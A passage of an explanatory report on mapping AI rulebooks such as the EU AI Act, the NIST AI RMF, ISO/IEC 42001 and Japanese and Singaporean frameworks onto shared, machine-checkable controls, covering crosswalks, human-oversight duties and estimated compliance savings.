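# Mapping national AI rulebooks onto shared, machine-enforceable controls

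## The rulebooks, and what it means to map one onto another

A rulebook for artificial intelligence (AI) is any law, standard, framework or guideline that sets out how organisations should build or use AI, whether or not it is binding. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), the OECD tracks well over a thousand AI policy initiatives, most of them non-binding. A company that sells one product in Paris, Tokyo and Singapore faces several rulebooks with overlapping requirements. Compliance teams, standards bodies and researchers have therefore tried to map rulebooks onto one another, hoping to produce a single list of measures that works for all of them. Some also want software to check those measures automatically.

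How far mapping can work depends partly on the rulebooks being mapped. The main ones differ in who issued them, in their legal force, and in whether they govern an AI system, an organisation or a process.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a binding law that applies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its duties start later. It governs individual AI systems, and the duties that apply to each system depend mainly on the purpose its maker intends for it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The second covers high-risk systems, which are subject to most of the requirements. The third covers systems with transparency duties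 only, and the fourth covers all other systems, which the Act leaves largely unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

A high-risk system is one that the Act subjects to its main requirements because of its intended purpose or the product it is part of. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, sets out both routes into the category:

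- **By purpose (Annex III).** The annex lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas escapes the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only improves work that a person has already finished. A system that profiles people never escapes.
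- **By product (Annex I).** The system is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires an outside body to assess it before sale.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and narrowed the product route. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A table that correctly linked the AI safety component of a factory robot to the AI Act's own articles in June 2026 was therefore out of date by August.

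The duties of people and companies depend on their role. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that makes software for sorting job applications is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. Importers and distributors have separate roles.

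The core requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15:

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider identifies, evaluates and reduces foreseeable risks throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10, data:** training, validation and testing data meet quality criteria, which include examination for bias.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** before sale, the provider draws up documents that demonstrate compliance.
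- **Article 12, logging:** the system automatically records events over its lifetime.
- **Article 13, information:** instructions for use come with the system, and deployers can interpret its output.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system performs at an appropriate level and withstands errors and manipulation.

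Article 50 works differently, because it applies according to what a system does, whether or not the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* divides the duties by role. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect it. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. They must also label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, but a spell-check is not enough. Fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) appeared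 on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before these duties took effect.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems no longer start on 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act. Many papers and compliance guides from 2026 give that date as the start of the high-risk rules.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
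| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, governance bodies, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
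| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the same start dates for the high-risk rules. The European Union justified the delay by citing a lack of national authorities and harmonised standards, the European technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but this exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities.

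The amendment changed some duties as well as dates. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A company whose internal checklist still uses the old Article 4 is holding itself to more than the law requires.

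### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and there is no certificate for following it. It covers the process by which an organisation finds and handles the risks of AI over a system's life. Its four functions are Govern, which covers policies, roles and culture; Map, which covers a system's context and the risks that arise in it; Measure, which covers testing and tracking; and Manage, which covers deciding which risks to act on and how.

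The functions are divided into categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories, each a short description of an outcome. Map 3.5, for example, describes an organisation that has defined, assessed and documented its processes for human oversight, but it sets no minimum standard for those processes. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, with twelve areas of risk and more than two hundred suggested actions. Dhiman reports that NIST is now revising the base framework.

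ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It is voluntary too, but an accredited body can audit an organisation against it and issue a certificate, which typically lasts three years with a surveillance audit each year. The standard governs the organisation, and Clauses 4 to 10 set requirements for its management system: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. An organisation selects the controls its risks call for and justifies leaving out the rest. Other annexes give guidance on the controls, list typical sources of AI risk and discuss use in particular sectors.

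Some of the controls in that annex are very broad. Under one of them, the organisation defines and documents its processes for the responsible use of AI systems. Two companies can satisfy it with procedures that have almost nothing in common.

Dhiman, who builds a combined taxonomy of the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, argues that they differ in three ways that go beyond vocabulary and that no mapping will remove. The first is legal status. The second is what each instrument governs, since an auditor who certifies a company's management system has not assessed whether a particular product may enter the EU market. The third is how each treats risk. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk largely because its purpose appears on a list, while an organisation using the NIST framework assesses risk in context and revisits the result. A recruitment tool could therefore be high-risk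 in the EU and a modest risk in its owner's NIST assessment, even if both classifications were correct. The paper is a conceptual study with no field validation, but this argument rests on the design of the instruments and is hard to dispute.

### Japan, Singapore, Korea and China

Two Japanese ministries, one for economy and trade (METI) and one for communications (MIC), merged their earlier guidance into the AI Guidelines for Business. Version 1.0 is dated April 2024 and version 1.1 March 2025 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). The guidelines are voluntary. Their main part sets out shared principles, including safety, fairness, transparency and accountability, for AI developers, AI providers and AI business users, and separate appendices address each role.

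These roles do not match the European ones. In Japan's rulebook, an "AI provider" is a business that builds AI into a product or service and offers it to others, while the company that creates the model or system is the "AI developer". The EU's "provider" can be either. Matching the two rulebooks by role name will therefore assign some duties to the wrong company.

Japan also passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025. The Act mostly directs the government, setting up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and providing for a national plan. It gives businesses a duty to cooperate with public policy but sets no fines for failing to do so. The detailed expectations remain in the voluntary guidelines.

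Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify in 2022, and a foundation has developed it as open-source software since 2023. It is the closest of the voluntary rulebooks to a working test. A company checks its system against eleven principles through process checks and technical tests. It answers the process checks with documents, and software runs the technical tests on the model for qualities such as fairness and robustness. Process checks cover human agency and oversight, one of the eleven principles. AI Verify reports results but sets no pass mark.

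Singapore's Model AI Governance Frameworks are also voluntary. The general framework was published in 2019, with a second edition in 2020, and was followed by frameworks for generative AI in 2024 and AI agents in January 2026. Under the general framework, companies choose how closely a person should supervise a system based on how likely and how severe the harm could be. Supervision ranges from a person approving each decision to the system acting alone.

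South Korea's AI Basic Act is a binding law that took effect on 22 January 2026. It places duties such as risk management and human oversight on businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, and requires labels on generated content. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. China regulates AI by type of service rather than through a single law. Its binding measures cover recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023), public generative AI services (2023) and the labelling of generated content (2025).

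### From principle to evidence

Human oversight appears in nearly all of these rulebooks, so it is a convenient example for tracing a general aim down to a record in a file. The example starts with the AI Act, which has the fullest text on oversight.

*Recital 73*, a passage of the preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the principle that people should be able to oversee how a high-risk system functions and make sure it is used as intended. A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duty by itself.

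The requirement turns that aim into a legal duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
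3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Words such as "effectively" and "appropriate" make this an open-textured standard: regulators and courts settle its meaning case by case.

A control is a specific, checkable measure that an organisation takes to meet a requirement. Suppose a software company (the provider) sells a credit-scoring system to a bank (the deployer). Article 14 allows for measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out, so one requirement can produce controls in both companies. The software company's control might be: "A loan officer can reverse any refusal before the customer receives it, and the system logs the reversal." *Article 26* also requires deployers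 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank's control might therefore be: "Every refusal goes to a named officer who has completed the training and may reverse it without a manager's approval." Neither sentence appears in the Act, so each company had to decide what effective oversight meant for loans.

One rule in the Act is almost a control already. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule suits policy as code, which means writing rules in a language that software can evaluate, so that it can pass, flag or block a system automatically. A program could block any action until two different staff accounts had confirmed the match. The accounts alone would not show whether both people were competent,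 or whether the second had looked at the image before confirming. The check would also have to reflect which country's law applied, because the rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The next step is a test. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. A threshold is the number that a measurement must reach for the test to pass. The article supplies neither the metric nor the number, and the choice of test matters a great deal. The software company could check that the reversal button works, which takes an afternoon, but the system would pass even if no officer ever pressed the button. Or the company could recruit loan officers, slip 100 wrongly scored applications into their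 queue and require them to catch, say, 90. This harder test is much closer to the aim of Article 14 because it would expose automation bias. It still measures a proxy, a quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly, and officers who catch planted errors in a trial may do worse on a busy working day.

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before it reaches the market, when the bank's officers may never have seen it. Only later records can show whether oversight works at the bank.

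Those records are the evidence, meaning the test results, logs and documents that show someone carried out a control. For the bank, they would include training certificates, written delegations of authority, and logs of how often officers reversed a refusal and how long they spent on each case. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists human oversight among the gaps it sees in deployers' files, because teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not what training they have had or whether anyone has ever overruled the machine.

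A crosswalk is a table that links the provisions of one rulebook to the corresponding provisions of another, usually at the level of requirements. NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, which compares the AI RMF with Japan's guidelines, has a row for human oversight. The row lists three AI RMF provisions: Govern 3.2 (oversight roles), Map 2.2 (documenting a system's limits and how people will oversee its output) and Map 3.5 (the oversight process). It links them to the safety, fairness and accountability sections in the main text of Japan's guidelines and to nine places in the appendices.

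A unified control set goes a step further by linking each control in a single list to the provisions it serves in several rulebooks. The bank could write its rule about refusals once, tag it with Article 26 of the AI Act, Map 3.5 and the matching Japanese sections, and keep one set of logs for all three. This avoids duplicate work if each tag means that the control satisfies the provision. But a tag may mean only that they concern the same subject, and the two meanings are easy to confuse on a spreadsheet. In the NIST table, the comment beside human oversight is "No differences noted", which, according to a footnote, means that the comparison identified no major conceptual differences and does not imply that there are none.

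## The case for shared controls

Supporters of shared controls note that rulebooks from Brussels, Washington, Tokyo and Singapore repeatedly call for the same activities. Dhiman finds five that the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 have in common. Under all three, an organisation should govern a system throughout its life, build that work around risk management, document and disclose what it does, keep people in charge, and monitor its suppliers.

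Shared controls can also reduce compliance costs. Testing a credit-scoring model for bias takes skilled people and suitable data, but a company can simply email the finished report to a second auditor. A company that runs a separate compliance programme for each rulebook may pay for the test, or at least the write-up, several times. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), a study of AI in road traffic, describes the goal as governance "implemented once and demonstrated three times".

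Another argument for shared controls is safety. Suppose the AI at a smart intersection fails to detect a pedestrian. The carmaker blames the roadside data, the roadside vendor blames a model update from the cloud, and the cloud operator blames the roadside configuration. Each firm can show that it complied with its own reading of the same rulebook, but none has the whole record. In a case like this, shared controls would be useful even if paperwork cost nothing.

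### The official crosswalks

Governments have made the case mainly by publishing crosswalks. In October 2023 NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released one that links the AI RMF to AI Verify. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), calls the two frameworks "interoperable" and says the mapping would make it clearer to companies how to meet both and reduce their compliance costs, though it doesn't estimate by how much. At the same event, thirteen developers and deployers, including Google, OpenAI and Grab, met ministers and agreed that countries should cooperate to reduce fragmentation. The current *AI Verify Testing Framework* goes further, claiming consistency with frameworks from ASEAN, the EU, the OECD and the US.

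Japan, Korea and several standards bodies followed. These are the main entries in NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the agency's public list:

| Date | What the AI RMF is paired with | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI Verify | NIST, working with IMDA |
| April 2024 | ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339, on AI life cycles and applications | INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards |
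| April 2024 | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business: terminology | Japan AI Safety Institute, with NIST |
| September 2024 | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business: concepts | Japan AI Safety Institute, with NIST |
| December 2024 | Korea's Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI | Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) |
| May 2025 | AI Verify (for NIST's generative AI profile) | IMDA |
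| August 2025 | ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment | INCITS |
| No date given | ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft |

NIST staff review every submission before posting it, but they check only a few things, including that the crosswalk reflects the AI RMF accurately and does not advertise a product. NIST states that a listing does not endorse the other rulebook or imply that either document comprehensively covers the other. Because the accuracy check covers only the AI RMF, readers have to judge for themselves whether Microsoft's crosswalk, for example, also reflects ISO/IEC 42001 accurately.

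Binding AI law is almost absent from the list. Its one EU entry, from January 2023, relates NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI to the Commission's proposed AI Act, well before the final text. The Korean entry covers a guidebook, not the AI Basic Act. The official crosswalks therefore support the claim that a company can work on several voluntary rulebooks at once, but anyone who wants to add the AI Act has to turn to researchers, consultants and industry bodies.

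### One row in full

GOVERN 1, the first category of the AI RMF, describes an organisation whose policies, processes, procedures and practices for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks are in place, transparent and effective. NIST (2023) lists 17 references to AI Verify beside this description, such as "Robustness 6.1.1", without comment. The Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit that works on data protection, provides the text for each number in *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process* (2024).

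| AI Verify check | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1.1 | Follow three guides from Singapore's data protection regulator, on the key concepts of the privacy act, on accountability and on impact assessments |
| Reproducibility 3.2.1 | Verify the quality of the data, such as its accuracy, completeness, source, age and relevance |
| Reproducibility 3.11.1 | Record the statistical distribution of inputs and outputs, so that a retrained model that diverges stands out |
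| Reproducibility 3.14.1 | Monitor the live model continuously and revalidate it periodically, looking at drift, accuracy, response time and errors |
| Safety 4.1.1 | Assess how much is at stake, send the assessment to the people accountable for the system, and document the reasons for the chosen controls |
| Safety 4.3.1 | Assign a reviewer who knows the model's downstream use to review it after deployment |
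| Security 5.4.1 | Secure the development environment, including access to it |
| Security 5.5 | Put security measures in place for deployment and monitoring |
| Security 5.7 | Put security measures in place for the end of the system's life |
| Robustness 6.1.1 | Keep data current, complete and representative of the place of use, and compare live data with training data |
| Robustness 6.5 | Have a strategy against black-box attacks on the live system (attacks by people who can see only its inputs and outputs) |
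| Fairness 7.2 | Have processes that test for bias throughout the system's life |
| Fairness 7.7 | Give people a way to flag bias, discrimination or poor performance |
| Fairness 7.8 | Put mechanisms in place to ensure fairness |
| Data Governance 8.3.1 | Make sure that someone has assessed data practices against the relevant law or industry standards, and has taken steps to mitigate problems |
| Human Agency and Oversight 10.1.2 | Run a data management system that gives each role, such as model reviewer, the information it needs |
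| Organisational Considerations 12.1 | "In development" |

The last check, 12.1, had no text yet. It probably concerned resources, because AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which compares AI Verify with ISO/IEC 42001, matches 12.1 to the ISO controls on documenting data, tools, computing and staff.

AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist* requires a company to answer each check with yes, no or not applicable, and to support each yes with documentary evidence. A bank that could answer yes to all sixteen written checks would have data-quality results, drift logs, bias tests and access rules on file. An assessor could largely determine from these records whether the bank has working practices for managing AI risk. This is the overlap that the two governments had in mind.

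The two columns differ in scope, however, because GOVERN 1 covers the organisation and most of the checks cover one system. A bank could give sixteen yes answers for its credit-scoring model without taking the same care with its fraud detector.

Reuse of evidence is easier to see across the whole table than in a single row. Fairness 7.2, the check on bias testing, appears opposite ten of the AI RMF's 19 categories, so one well-run testing process gives a company something relevant to show for more than half of the framework's categories. The 2025 crosswalk for generative AI is more precise. In it, NIST (2025) and IMDA map individual suggested actions and link none of them to more than four checks. A few checks are still linked to many actions, including Accountability 9.10.1, which is linked to 19. IMDA and NIST describe the table only as support for organisations that want to align their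 work with both countries' recommendations.

### Transparency in the American and Japanese texts

Two rulebooks can use the same heading for different things. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, the terminology table, lists the American and Japanese definitions side by side, and transparency is one of the clearest mismatches. NIST treats transparency as a property of a system, the extent to which information about the system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. Japan's guidelines treat it as a duty on businesses, which should give stakeholders appropriate information, within a reasonable scope that depends on the social context, and keep the system verifiable as far as is necessary and technically possible.

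A loan officer uses the bank's credit-scoring system every day, but the applicant may never see it. On a literal reading, a clear explanation screen for officers would go a long way toward meeting NIST's definition. Japan's term "stakeholders" is broader and easily includes an applicant who has just been denied a mortgage, but the screen would do nothing for that person.

The other difference is verifiability. Japan's guidelines don't define validation, and they cover the ability to check a system under transparency. NIST puts validation under a separate characteristic, "valid and reliable". The same test records would therefore belong in the transparency file for Japan and in the validity file for the US. A company that knows this can keep one set of records with two labels, and avoiding that kind of confusion is a good reason to publish a terminology crosswalk.

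Five months later NIST and its Japanese counterpart published their concepts crosswalk. They wrote "No differences noted" beside 33 of the 39 topics they compared, including "Accountability and Transparency". The phrase rules out only major conceptual differences. The other six topics differ in emphasis. On decommissioning, for instance, NIST stresses procedures and responsibilities for shutting a system down safely, whereas Japan stresses what to tell stakeholders after its use ends. Both mention the risk of drift, the gradual change in data or behaviour that makes a model less accurate, and NIST adds a regular process for detecting and responding to it.

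A score of 33 out of 39 is good evidence that the two governments have the same concerns. It is weaker evidence that Japan's guidelines contain nothing extra, because the institutes took their list of topics from the Playbook, NIST's companion guide to the AI RMF. The terminology table lists several terms that the guidelines define and the AI RMF does not, including fair competition and innovation, but those two have no rows in the concepts table and so could not count as differences.

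### How mappers describe a relationship

Microsoft's table for ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST hosts, links the subcategory Govern 2.2, on training staff and partners in AI risk management, to the ISO clause on competence. The link doesn't show whether a training course satisfies the ISO clause, or whether staff who are already competent satisfy Govern 2.2 without a course. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) explain how to map documents more clearly in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477). This internal NIST report covers cybersecurity and privacy rules, but they expect the approach to work for other content too.

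They ask mappers to do three things:

1. **Write down the use case.** Who will use the mapping, and why? Which kinds of provision does it cover, in which direction does it run, and how complete is it meant to be?
2. **Choose a style of relationship.** The simplest is the bare crosswalk, which records only that two provisions are related. A "structural" mapping records which provisions are parts of others, usually within one document. A "supportive" mapping records whether one provision helps to achieve another, and whether it is just one way of doing so, an essential part, or something that must come first. It can also record that two provisions contradict each other. A "set theory" mapping records how far their contents overlap.
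3. **Compare the provisions pair by pair.** Mappers begin with a sample, have other experts review it, and note the reason for each link.

Mappers using the set theory style also have to say whether they compared the wording, the meaning or the practical result, because the choice can change the relationship they report. Two NIST frameworks contain nearly the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people.

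Scarfone and colleagues take their examples from security and privacy. The following pairs apply the same types, by meaning, to AI rulebooks.

| Relationship | AI example | What a company can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | A is AI Verify 3.2 and B is AI Verify 8.1. Both call for measures to ensure data quality over time, one under reproducibility and the other under data governance. | Work done for either serves both. |
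| A is a subset of B | A is AI Verify 5.7, on security at the end of a system's life. B is NIST's Govern 1.7, on phasing systems out safely. | Meeting B covers A. Meeting A covers only part of B. |
| A is a superset of B | A is Article 10 of the AI Act, on data. B is the set of data management controls in ISO/IEC 42001, which Butt and colleagues read as less detailed. | Meeting A covers B. Meeting B leaves part of A undone. |
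| A intersects with B | A is Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight. B is NIST's Map 3.5, on the oversight process. | Neither covers the other, so the company has to check both. |

Map 3.5 and Article 14 intersect on oversight, which appears in nearly every rulebook. Map 3.5 covers the organisation's procedure, while Article 14 covers the system's design. A firm could write an excellent procedure for a system that nobody can stop, or install a stop button without recording who may press it.

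Both provisions in the equal pair come from the same rulebook. Drafters in different countries are unlikely to write the same sentence, so pairs that cross a border will more often fall into the other rows. This affects the choice of mapping style, because Scarfone and colleagues recommend set theory for documents whose provisions mostly match or contain one another, with relatively few that merely intersect. They also note that software can convert most set theory relationships into supportive ones, but an expert has to reread the intersections. Software can also reduce any detailed mapping to a bare crosswalk by deleting the relationship types, but adding them to a crosswalk requires a person to read both documents. Most of the official AI tables are bare crosswalks.

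### From a table to a single list of controls

Building a unified control set requires more decisions than building a crosswalk, because it involves writing controls as well as linking existing requirements. Butt and colleagues describe these decisions most fully. Their framework, UGAF-ITS, combines the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 for intelligent transportation systems, in which vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud services all run AI and often belong to different organisations.

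They first split the rulebooks into single duties that someone could assess one at a time. This gave them 154: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from the NIST framework. They left out eight duties in the AI Act that concern outside assessors, market authorities and CE marking (the mark that declares conformity with EU law), along with ten NIST subcategories that they regarded as context-setting. Next they labelled each duty by subject, type, the evidence it calls for and the stage of the system's life. Duties with matching labels became candidates for a merger, and each pair then faced three tests:

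- **Intent:** do both duties require the same action on the same thing, such as a dataset or a risk register? If not, they stay apart.
- **Evidence:** would one document satisfy an assessor who asked about either duty? If not, the duties can still merge, but the control needs more than one document.
- **Strictness:** does everything that satisfies one duty also satisfy the other?

The strictness test compares the sets of possible implementations that satisfy each duty. Let S(a) be the set for duty a and S(b) the set for duty b. If S(a) = S(b), the duties are interchangeable. If S(a) is a proper subset of S(b), then a is stricter, and the merged control takes its content from a. If neither set contains the other, the merged control requires both duties, and only the implementations in S(a) ∩ S(b) satisfy it. The subsets here run in the opposite direction to those in NIST IR 8477, which compares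 the contents of the rules, because fewer implementations satisfy a rule that demands more.

The worked example, on data quality, started with twelve duties concerning datasets: four from ISO/IEC 42001, five from Article 10 of the AI Act and three from the NIST framework. The intent test separated the duties on data quality from those on examining data for unfair bias, which became another control. Article 10 had the strictest quality duties, so it supplied the shared control's content, and the ISO and NIST duties were kept as links. Article 10(5) of the original Act also permitted providers to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, under certain conditions. ISO and NIST have no such permission, so Butt and colleagues kept it as an EU extension next to the shared control.

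The result is a control called Data Quality Assurance. The same data quality report serves as evidence for this control and for the separate control on bias. At the smart intersection, the company that installed the roadside sensors produces the report, but the transport authority, as deployer, is responsible for the data. The two therefore need a contract that requires the company to give the authority the report. If that contract isn't signed, three firms could end up blaming one another after an accident.

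The 154 duties became twelve controls in eight subject areas. Eighteen documentation duties merged into one control, with the minimum set by Annex IV of the AI Act, which prescribes the contents of the technical file. Human oversight merged less well. Article 14 and ISO/IEC 42001 each have requirements that the other lacks, so the two oversight controls require everything in both. Some of the catalogue's ISO references are wrong because they point to controls such as A.15 and A.18, but the standard's annex stops at A.10.

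The number of controls depends on how broadly each one is written, so twelve does not measure how alike the rulebooks are. Butt and colleagues count 39 controls in AEGIS, a control set from the research firm Forrester that covers much of the same material, and 42 in the Unified Control Framework from the company Credo AI. The link back to each source keeps a broad control usable, because an auditor can follow it from "maintain system documentation" to the exact items in Annex IV.

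### Three other designs

**The Unified AI Governance Taxonomy** (Dhiman) covers the same three rulebooks without limiting itself to one industry, and adds a way to compare them before merging them. It has five layers: the purpose of a rule, what it governs, how it treats risk, the controls it calls for, and the evidence that proves those controls. Dhiman traces protection against discrimination through all five. The principle becomes a fairness policy for the organisation, then a method for measuring bias, then the specific duties in Article 10, and finally a documented bias evaluation. A designer can follow this chain from the principle to the evidence, while an auditor can start with the evidence and work back.

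The controls themselves sit in eight domains:

- accountability
- risk and impact assessment
- data
- transparency and records
- human oversight
- robustness and security
- monitoring after release
- suppliers and general-purpose models

Dhiman chose domains broad enough to remain in place when a law changes. For example, the 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules changes a date attached to several controls but not the domains.

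To apply shared controls to a credit-scoring system, a bank first enters the system in an inventory and records that the AI Act classes it as high-risk. It then takes its organisational policies from ISO/IEC 42001, its method for finding and measuring risk from the NIST functions, and its binding minimum requirements from the AI Act. It uses the same records for all three: model documentation, evaluations of bias and performance, decision logs and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Once the system is running, the bank monitors it for drift and updates the controls.

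The bank keeps three separate risk ratings throughout, one for each rulebook, so a favourable internal measurement can never overwrite the legal classification. This separation is the taxonomy's best feature, because a single averaged score would eventually lead a manager to conclude that a high-risk system needed no special care.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, publishes an AI Controls Matrix. The accompanying *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* set out what to inspect at a company that supplies models. To check legal compliance, the auditor lists the requirements that apply, such as the AI Act, data protection law, export controls and intellectual property rights in training data. The auditor then reads the licences for training datasets and the contracts with data suppliers, and looks for a formal process that tracks changes in the law. A single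 inspection thus gathers material for several rulebooks. The approach suits companies that already undergo security audits, but it depends heavily on the auditor knowing what each law requires. The guidelines are audit instructions and don't test whether the shared approach saves money.

*SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026) starts from one rulebook and attaches others to it. Canada has no general AI law. A bill to create one died in January 2025, and the government confirmed in June 2026 that it would not introduce a replacement. Organisations instead face a mixture of federal and provincial rules. A lender that operates nationally must satisfy the federal privacy law and Quebec's rules on automated decisions, plus Ontario's public-sector rules if it serves the government there.

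Etemad, of the Canadian company Scitus Solutions, organises Canadian duties under the four functions of the AI RMF and its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. For example, the federal transparency notice, Ontario's accountability framework and Quebec's disclosure duty all appear under "accountable and transparent". The amount of work depends on four levels of impact, which Etemad takes from the federal directive on automated decisions. At the third level, the framework adds peer review for federal bodies and a fuller privacy assessment in Quebec.

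This design is easy to extend because adding a province requires new attachments but not a new frame. It still needs constant attention. The first version, in June 2025, had 31 controls, and the second, in July 2026, had 57. Etemad attributes the growth to new Canadian regulation, including regulators' first findings on training data for generative AI, and to new threats from AI agents and AI supply chains.

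### How large is the saving?

Butt and colleagues give the most precise figure. They listed the documents that an operator would need if it ran three separate compliance programmes, and counted 37. Their shared set has 20, which is 45.9% fewer. The saving depends on the size of the deployment:

| Deployment | Documents, separate programmes | Documents, shared set | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| City intersection, 12 AI components | 37 | 20 | 45.9% |
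| Motorway corridor, 7 components | 37 | 20 | 45.9% |
| Bus corridor, 5 components | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| Rural intersection, 2 components | 16 | 12 | 25% |

These numbers come from four deployment descriptions that Butt and colleagues wrote themselves, based on published descriptions of such systems. Their software counted the documents, and no operator supplied data or reviewed the descriptions. Butt and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the results describe the structure of their catalogue and do not show that a company using it would satisfy an auditor.

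The percentage also depends on starting with 37 documents. An operator that already uses one risk register for all its programmes would start with fewer, and the saving would be only 20% if it started with 25. Counting documents is a rough way to measure work. A technical file that follows Annex IV and has extra sections for ISO and NIST could be as long as the three files it replaces. Taking the strictest version of each duty can even add work if a company then applies the control to products it never sells in the EU.

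According to Etemad, organisations that assess each Canadian jurisdiction separately need 12 to 16 weeks and end up with three to five disconnected sets of documents. Etemad demonstrates the proposed remedy on three illustrative scenarios: a visa triage system, a hospital's diagnostic tool and a hiring system. Because these cases are invented, they cannot show how many of those weeks an organisation would save.

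Dhiman expects a single register of controls to lower the recurring cost of parallel programmes, but leaves measuring this to later research. That research would apply the taxonomy to a portfolio of real systems, compare the number of duplicated controls and records with the number under separate programmes, and count the gaps each approach detects. Butt and colleagues also still need independent experts to assess the mappings, auditors to try the tool, and an operator to use it on a real road.

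## The case for writing the controls as code

A shared control set can reduce the number of documents a company keeps, but people still write them, and others read them to decide whether the company complies. Some researchers would hand most of this work to software. Marino and Lane (2026) go furthest. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, they argue that the only realistic way for companies to comply with AI law will be to run algorithms that check an AI system throughout its life and repair it when it doesn't comply.

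They argue partly from cost, citing estimates that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system and as much as €400,000 for some types. The 17% figure dates from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, so it is a rough guide at best. A company that sells in several countries would pay more.

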